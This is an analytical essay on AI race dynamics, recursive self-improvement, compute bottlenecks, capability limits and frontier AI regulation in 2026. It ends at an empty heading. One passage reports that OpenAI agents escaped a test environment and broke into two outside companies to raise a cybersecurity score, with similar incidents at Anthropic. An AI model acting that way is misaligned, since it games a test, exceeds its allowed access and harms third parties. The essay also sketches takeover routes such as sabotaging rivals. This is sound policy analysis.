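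There is a mathematical reason to take the constant lag as the starting point. If a developer's speed depends only on how capable its own AI is, a follower that reaches a given level will progress from there exactly as fast as the leader did. If both developers' capability C grows according to the same rule, dC/dt = f(C), the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, even if growth is explosive. The feedback loop by itself therefore widens the capability lead but doesn't change the time lead. The time lead can change only if the developers differ in something else or affect each other.

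### What would change the lag

A follower with fewer chips or weaker researchers would fall further behind. If it makes the same progress at 80 percent of the leader's speed, it loses another three months for every year the leader takes. If progress accelerated very quickly, the lag would have little calendar time to grow, but each month of it would represent more progress. If the leader made ten years of progress in one year, an initial three-month lag would grow to six months, which at that pace is five years of progress.

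Revenue could also lengthen the lag. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. The leader sells each level of capability while it is the best available. When the follower reaches that level three months later, customers can already buy something better, so the follower earns less from it and can buy fewer chips. Because this mechanism requires neither secrecy nor exotic technology, it is one of the more plausible ways for a modest time lead to grow.

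If the feedback loop were strong enough, chips might be worth more for research than for serving customers. A leader might then stop selling access to its best model, which would keep rivals from using it in their own research. Developers are already shifting some of their chips to this use. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

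Other forces help the follower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A follower with a constant share of that stock reaches each level of capability with about a third more chips than if it had got there three months earlier. It also knows which approaches worked for the leader and can hire people who helped develop them.

Other leading developers are also using AI to speed up their AI research. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up its training and releases. Both remarks come second-hand from *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, and executives have reasons to say such things on earnings calls.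 Still, it would be surprising if Google were not doing this, given how good its models are. A leader has a much smaller advantage if its rivals use AI that is almost as good than if they work by hand.

### Whether research gets harder too fast

Economists model the difficulty of research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level, and let L be the amount of research labour. In one common form, the growth rate of A is

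L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows over time. Steady progress in farming and semiconductors has needed more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of AI algorithms, including one by Eth and Davidson for Forethought, also find no self-sustaining acceleration from this source alone.

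The result can change when AI does the research. Suppose doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so that L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes A^(λ−β). If the ratio λ/β, called the *return to research*, is above 1, this rate rises over time and the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, right on the boundary. But today's AI does only part of the research, so they also need to know how much a better model adds to research effort. An efficiency gain of about 15 percent raises a model's ECI score by one point. With a return of 1, the loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

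Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when the benefits of AI to engineers were still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

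A few changes to the assumptions show that this conclusion is fragile. The last three rows below are calculated from figures in the same paper.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| AI made engineers only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain came entirely in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |
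| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, and research effort still triples | 7% | 9% |

The tenfold growth rate, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold rate covers only pre-training. AI can help with every stage, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the narrower figure. But research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold since developers started running large numbers of AI agents, which would lower the return. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research group that tests AI capabilities, calls the calibration very loose and says it can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

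A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. If 9 percent against a threshold of 15 is taken as a reproduction number of 0.6, an initial improvement of 10 units leads to another 6, then 3.6 and so on, for a total of 25. Progress would be two and a half times as fast as without feedback, and a three-month lag would equal seven and a half months of progress without it, so the leader would be further ahead but could still be caught.

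The same 9 percent figure gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps its owner at any one time. A 2-point lead, like OpenAI's in September, would make the leader's research about 19 percent more productive, which a rival could offset with a fifth more effort. A 14-point lead would make the leader's research more than three times as productive, and very few companies could outspend the leader by that much. Rivals therefore have a much better chance of closing a gap before a large acceleration than after one.

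### The chips that experiments need

AI systems that do research still have to test their ideas, and many tests require training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments and other training that never became part of a product. If chips limit the number of experiments, more or smarter AI systems may do little to speed up research.

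How much they add depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, good thinking can replace experiments, for example because a better researcher skips the ones that would have failed. When σ is near zero, each idea needs a fixed amount of compute and extra thinking is wasted. The table shows how much research output rises when thinking increases but the number of chips doesn't, if thinking initially accounts for 70 percent of the research input.

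| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the thinking | Output with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 times | 503 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 126 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Near 0 | No increase | No increase |

An intelligence explosion is possible if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, but would stop almost at once if it is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on AI developers. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models get larger, the estimate fell to about zero. Their data on research compute and wages were limited, so the paper mainly shows that the answer depends on this one modelling choice.

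The 70 percent share is also disputable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, bases it on US data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending, and uses it with an elasticity of 1. That figure covers all industries, but frontier AI uses far more equipment per researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a share of one third, ten times the thinking would multiply output by 2.2 instead of 5, and a thousand times the thinking would multiply it by 10 instead of 126.

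Some improvements also work only with more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that difference is inherent to the technology, a leader with better algorithms would have to wait for more chips to benefit fully from them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them, and might find others if chips became scarce.

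Human work can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Making AI more capable reduces the number of human-only tasks, while making it cheaper to run does not. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and AI did the rest instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast.

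Compute bottlenecks would weaken the case that the leader will pull away, but they would also shift the advantage from the developer with the best AI to the one with the most chips, which may be a different company. Google, which has its own chips, could gain from a bottleneck that held back Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What developers reported in 2026

Most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to work without any human in the loop. It means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person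 supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but didn't reach full autonomy in any area. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

If the 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would work only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since supervising it takes time. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built the index behind this figure from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

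Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026, and that staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies researchers more than doubled their output, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. That condition is demanding, because there is little pressure to keep code short when a model can write it in seconds.

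Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that METR later found a similar figure, with AI roughly doubling Anthropic's pace. This finding was the main reason the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, moved their most likely date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI gave one of its models a "High" rating for self-improvement for the first time.

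According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These are big improvements in seven months, but tasks of this length are still short by the standards of research. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

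OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. A team that would accept the first trade thinks it can do as much with agents and 60 percent of its people as with everyone and no agents, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and fairly close to a doubling. Opinions about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but these questions at least required researchers to weigh agents against staff and compute.

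METR ran one of the few tests outside the companies. It used a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time 33-fold over 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. It also reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. METR estimates that each 1 percent gain takes people about $2,500 worth of work, so $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4 percent.

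AI agents may be finding mainly the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots helping with an apple harvest. If the robots can reach only the low branches, a developer gets a one-time gain from them and then needs people again. Followers can use their own agents to find the same improvements a few months later, so such gains do little to create a lasting lead.

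So far, AI research assistance has not produced a visible gap between the leaders, whose November 2026 flagships were still close. This doesn't rule out a gap in 2027. The released models partly reflect research from before the sharpest rise in the use of agents, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration. When METR surveyed forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 percent. Those estimates predate nearly all of the evidence above and would probably be higher now.

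### From a research lead to power over everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead big enough to overpower all rivals. A developer that leads in AI research is still several steps from having such an advantage.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project might take those steps. The first project to build superintelligence could automate almost the entire economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this list speculative and thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays fast, and how much the project can do without outside help.

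Physical production is the slowest step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats rapid industrial growth as a separate stage from rapid research, and allows for a lag of a few years between research effort and new technology. This lag would postpone the leader's advantage without removing it. If a new weapon takes two years to get from design to use, a developer with a three-month lead would still get it three months before the follower. But other states would have two years to notice the factories and respond.

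History gives some reason to doubt that a long lead is decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not use those four years to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and it chose not to start another war. This shows that a large rival may stay independent even when another country has a major advantage in one technology. The comparison is rough, because a superintelligent system might give its owner advantages in many fields at once, including planning and persuasion.

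The most worrying routes to dominance don't require factories. A developer that could break into almost any computer system might sabotage its rivals' training runs or steal their work within days, without an army. The developer would find it hard to turn such attacks into lasting control of territory, but it might not need to, because stopping its rivals would be enough to protect its lead while it took the slower steps.

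A private company is less likely than a government to get this far. Forethought points out that the company's own government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take the company over once it becomes too powerful. Anthropic would also be constrained because others own the buildings that house much of its compute. A government-led project faces fewer such limits, but other countries could still threaten to go to war or cut off essential chipmaking supplies unless they got access to the model. Those threats work only if foreign governments find out in time, which is harder when the fastest progress happens inside a laboratory.

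A decisive strategic advantage for a single company therefore looks quite unlikely even after a strong acceleration, because both its rivals and its government would have to fail to react. It is still likely enough to take seriously, given how bad it could be. A leader could also dominate the market or greatly influence governments with a far smaller advantage.

### Three brakes and who would apply them

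Forethought suggests three ways to prevent the leading project from getting a decisive strategic advantage:

- outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI, to stop it from seeking influence illegitimately
- a duty to offer cheap access to models that are nearly as good as its best
- a duty to sell other developers the weights of models trained with ten times less effective compute than its best model

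Forethought believes measures like these could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

The duty to sell weights is the most precise of the three, and it has the advantage that it would matter most when the leader was pulling away fastest. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how capability rises with compute, a tenfold difference in effective compute is worth about 15 points on the ECI, which is about a year of progress at the current pace. The rule would therefore hardly affect American developers that are two to three and a half months apart. If the pace rose tenfold, the leader would gain 15 points in less than six weeks. A follower three months back would then be 35 points behind, and could buy a model that closed more than half of the gap.

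It would also be hard to administer. A regulator would have to know about the leader's unreleased models, since the best one might never go on sale. It would have to measure effective compute, which depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers' estimates of that range from threefold to tenfold a year. The leader would have a reason to report a low figure. Every sale would create another copy that someone could steal. Buyers would also still need enough chips to run the model.

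Cheap access spreads the benefits more widely and exposes the weights less. But a low price does little good if the leader limits how much anyone can buy, so the rule would need to set quantities as well as prices. Cheap access would also help rivals catch up, because they could use the leader's model in their own research unless the terms of sale forbade it.

Outside oversight has made the most practical progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with its updated review. Outsiders can evidently influence what a company publishes. But these arrangements depend on the company's consent, which it could withdraw just when its lead becomes valuable.

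Only a government can compel a leader that has stopped cooperating, and for the three leading developers that means the United States. Its existing tool, antitrust law, is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of search in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. A developer with a three-month lead and AI that was speeding up its research would have pulled away long before such a case ended. A law to restrain such a developer would have to be in place beforehand, with a trigger that regulators could measure and powers they could use within weeks.

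The government might also prefer not to use it. A large American lead is an advantage over China, and a president who expected to benefit from the leader's systems would have little reason to hold the company back. The government would be very unlikely to make an American company sell weights to Chinese developers, so the rule could keep several American companies close together while their joint lead over China grew. China would then have to rely on its own efforts, theft or threats.

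Rival developers have the strongest motive to see the limits enforced, and they employ some of the few people who could tell whether the leader was hiding a better model. They can complain, sue and lobby while they are still close behind. If Congress waited until one company had clearly pulled away, its rivals would have less money and less up-to-date knowledge to offer, and the leader would have more of both to fight the law with.

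## How limits on capability change the number of leading developers

Forethought's brakes would slow a developer that is already pulling ahead of its rivals. A government could instead limit how capable anyone's AI may become. The boldest argument for such a limit is that nothing else can prevent a single winner.

That argument assumes that leads compound, meaning that being ahead helps a developer progress faster. It also assumes that nothing else, such as leaks, rivals' money or a government takeover, would stop the leader first. Finally, it assumes that the rule binds every serious competitor and lets inspectors check what each one is doing.

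Three American developers were close together in late 2026 without any legal limit on capability, which is evidence against the claim that only such a limit can prevent a single winner. The claim could still hold in a future where AI does most AI research. Even then, a badly designed limit could make a single winner more likely.

### A ceiling for everyone

Suppose a law forbids any model that scores above 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and developers below that ceiling gain 14 points a year, the current pace of the frontier. Suppose also that when the leader reaches the ceiling, its nearest rival is six months, or 7 points, behind.

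| Months after the leader reaches the ceiling | Leader, if it obeys | Leader, if it continues in secret | Follower, obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 | 173 |
| 3 | 180 | 183.5 | 176.5 |
| 6 | 180 | 187 | 180 |
| 12 | 180 | 194 | 180 |

The follower catches up after six months if the leader obeys the ceiling. But if the leader cheats, it is 14 points ahead after a year, twice its lead before the law took effect, because only its rivals have stopped at the ceiling. So for anyone who wants several developers, a ceiling that inspectors can't enforce is worse than no ceiling.

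The easiest way for a developer to cheat on a capability limit would be to sell a model just below it and use a better one for its own research. Inspectors could probably spot a very large training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a better training method would be harder to spot.

Better methods also reduce the effect of a ceiling on training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and each 15 percent increase adds a point, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, models would gain about 8 points a year with no extra compute. A leader that kept its methods secret could stay ahead as long as the ceiling lasted.

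Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set them and hasn't proposed any values. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a single number that isn't capped at 100 percent. But a developer can train a finished model to be much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous gains.

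Both Amodei and OpenAI want limits that developers can pass once their safeguards are good enough. Whether such a limit brings developers closer together depends on how freely they share safety research. Suppose the leader reaches the limit in January and needs nine months of safety work to pass it. A follower that arrives in July and also needs nine months stays six months behind. If the leader publishes its safety methods in October and the follower can adopt them in a month, the gap shrinks to one month.

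A ceiling on capability would also make the frontier cheaper to reach, because better methods would keep cutting the cost of matching the leader. More companies could then afford to compete, although they would be selling similar models and competition might eliminate their profits. Once the ceiling lifted, the number of leading developers could fall again, because they would restart from the same level and whoever had the most chips would move fastest.

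A milder option is to limit speed. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, with an exception for safety work. If every developer has to wait, the follower stays the same number of months behind, but slower progress makes the gap in capability smaller. If the rule doesn't cover a rival three months behind, the leader loses its whole head start in research during a 90-day wait, because the rival would finish training an equally good model just as the wait ended.

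### Licences and compliance costs

A licence to train models, or a duty to hire auditors, takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026. The same contract would take 40 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year. A small developer would need fewer evaluators, but some of the work, such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, costs about the same for any developer.

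Several American laws and bills therefore apply their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The legal publication Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the higher costs. Large customers, for instance, may demand the same paperwork from every supplier. A revenue test can also exempt a company that should worry regulators, such as a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell yet.

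A law that imposes similar duties on large and small firms can make a market more concentrated, as happened after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained the most.

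The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the increase lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A similar increase in the market for AI models would matter but would not bring it close to a monopoly. The concentration index for AI revenue would rise from about 3,060 (the estimate that includes Google) to 3,580, equivalent to going from 3.3 equal-sized firms to 2.8.

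GDPR did more harm to small products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Many of those apps had few users and earned almost nothing, so the finding is a better guide to the effect on small AI start-ups than on OpenAI or Meta.

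Compliance costs are therefore unlikely to decide how many developers lead. In the earlier example of a market with room for three developers, each had $4 billion to spare per generation of models, so new rules would push one out only if they cost each developer more than that. The rules could still drive out companies that might later have replaced a leader. A licence would be more dangerous if officials could refuse or delay it as they pleased, since they could then choose which developers lead.

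### A limit in only one country

If American developers alone stopped building more capable models, Chinese developers would close their gap of about seven months. The American companies would stay level with one another but lose the lead to China, where several developers also compete. A limit in one country can therefore move the frontier abroad without leaving one developer dominant.

Chinese progress might slow too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI above a certain capability may appear in a country or worldwide. They argue that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If copying accounted for half of Chinese progress, catching up would take 14 months instead of seven, and Chinese developers would then have no leader to copy.

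Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on learning from American models. The share is probably well above zero, because Chinese developers have made considerable efforts to copy Claude, but companies that design efficient models of their own would still make progress without American ones. Limits on chips would delay them further. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. These controls and limits would slow China without its agreement, but they would also widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, which works against the goal of having several close rivals in different countries.

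A limit in the European Union alone would have a different effect, because the leading developers are elsewhere. They could keep building more capable models and sell Europeans weaker ones.

### Whether careful developers fall behind

Regulation may affect which developers lead as well as how many, and the case for it rests on both. According to what can be called the selection argument, careful developers lose ground to reckless ones because they test for longer, hold models back and turn down some customers. If a small lead also brings more investment and better AI for research, the reckless developers pull further ahead each year. Publishing more safety research could widen their lead, since only the careful developers would slow down to apply it.

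The argument's first premise is that caution slows a developer down. Caution does use staff and compute. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. But a developer that moved 5 percent more slowly than its rivals would lose about two and a half weeks a year, so a seven-week lead would last nearly three years. One hiring success or research breakthrough could outweigh that loss.

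Caution can also help a developer compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice as a result. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, so his account deserves some skepticism, but it is plausible because experienced researchers are scarce. Anthropic's revenue also grew several-fold in 2026, even though the US Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk early that year after it refused to drop certain limits on military use of Claude.

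For one developer to dominate, its lead also has to compound. A small lead doesn't automatically become a large one, even when AI speeds up research. There is little evidence so far that leads compound, but the case would be much stronger if AI sped up AI research much more than it does now.

The premise that reckless developers are more dangerous is the easiest to accept, but it is hard to tell in advance which developers are reckless. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

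The remaining premise is that without a law, only careful developers adopt new safeguards. This seems true of burdensome safeguards but mostly false of easy ones. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI soon made the same promise. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the evaluators aren't getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

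The selection argument therefore describes a real pressure, but so far that pressure has had less effect than ordinary differences between companies. The argument supports requiring costly safeguards of every frontier developer. It doesn't show that a limit on capability is necessary, because a law requiring everyone to do the same testing would remove most of the advantage of skipping it.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

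In December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States set a limit on how capable an AI model could be.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a conditional limit. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. A developer could obey such an order and go on training more capable models in the United States.

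Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers must follow their plans, but they write the plans themselves. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and keeps a separate scaling policy that it treats as its real plan.

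New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws said a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked developers to agree on a framework for one immediately, so they don't seem to think their laws already let a regulator control the pace of development.

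Congress had considered bills but had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Republican congressman Chip Roy called a "non-starter". The White House accord that leading companies signed in September is voluntary.

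American developers can still face sudden government action. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises the government for improvising a heavy-handed response against one AI company in 2026, using powers Congress hadn't designed for frontier AI and without due process. Unlike a limit that applies to every developer, such an intervention could hold back one while its competitors carried on.

The forecast applies only if no law strictly limits AI capability, which is the case for now. This may change soon. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. However, President Trump can veto the bills they pass.

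### What happened when developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. If small delays were enough to make a developer fall behind, their rivals should have gained on them.

Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its model training. In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It narrowly led Epoch's index that month. By late November it was level with Anthropic, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

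OpenAI lost a narrow lead after it paused, but the pause may not be the reason. The top-ranked developer had often changed before anyone paused. Six weeks of progress is also worth only about 1.6 points on the index, which is far too imprecise to detect a loss that small. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the pause didn't remove it from the leading group.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to judge. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic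 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had already come out on November 9, so no model on the market in December could show the effect of the delay.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. During this period, the company can't use a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on its successors, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has also paused further general releases of frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

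Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a field where American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose first place. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 5 percent on the day of the announcement. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

These pauses make the selection argument less plausible in the version where any delay is fatal. They provide little evidence about the effects of a six-month pause, because companies choose when and for how long to pause, and are most likely to choose pauses they expect to survive. OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, which suggests that it would find a longer pause much harder to accept alone.

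### The argument over slowing down together

An agreement could let developers slow down without falling behind their rivals. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted developers to admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He didn't ask for a halt, but argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make it much safer.

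In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make more of this mandatory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally, or selling it. Regulators could block training or release when safety had not kept up with capability. He wants the rules to cover only frontier companies, and he opposes using them to shield developers from lawsuits or to stop states from setting stricter rules.

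According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all expressed support for the September essay, though this committed them to little. In November, OpenAI went further and proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. If such a limit held the leader to gains of 5 points a year while a follower kept gaining 14, the follower would close a 7-point gap in about nine months. OpenAI also said it wants many companies to succeed, rather than a race with one winner.

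Critics doubt that the leading developers should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was in the lead when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel and argues that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

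The charge of self-interest is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. An agreement to slow down would save the leaders money. Each spends heavily because the others do, so if all three trained new models half as often, they could cut costs without losing customers to one another, which is what a cartel usually wants. But slowing down would also let Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers catch up, unless the same rules bound them. Costly audits and licences protect incumbents more reliably, because they burden small companies most.

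Anthropic could sincerely fear disaster and still profit from the rules it proposes. The details of the rules are better evidence of whether they would protect incumbents than the company's motives are. The plan is less attractive for that purpose because it applies only to frontier companies, leaves developers open to lawsuits and lets states pass stricter rules. A system in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators would be easier to abuse.

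The Trump administration objects to a slowdown because of China. Alberto reports that Trump rejected one by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The objection is somewhat persuasive against a long halt in the United States alone, since Amodei himself thinks the best American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. It is much weaker against a delay of six weeks or three months, which would leave most of that lead intact. Mowshowitz also doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier far ahead if they reached it first.

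China's government could remove part of the difficulty by accepting similar limits, but the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side can treat the other's likely refusal as a reason not to slow down.

### What antitrust law forbids

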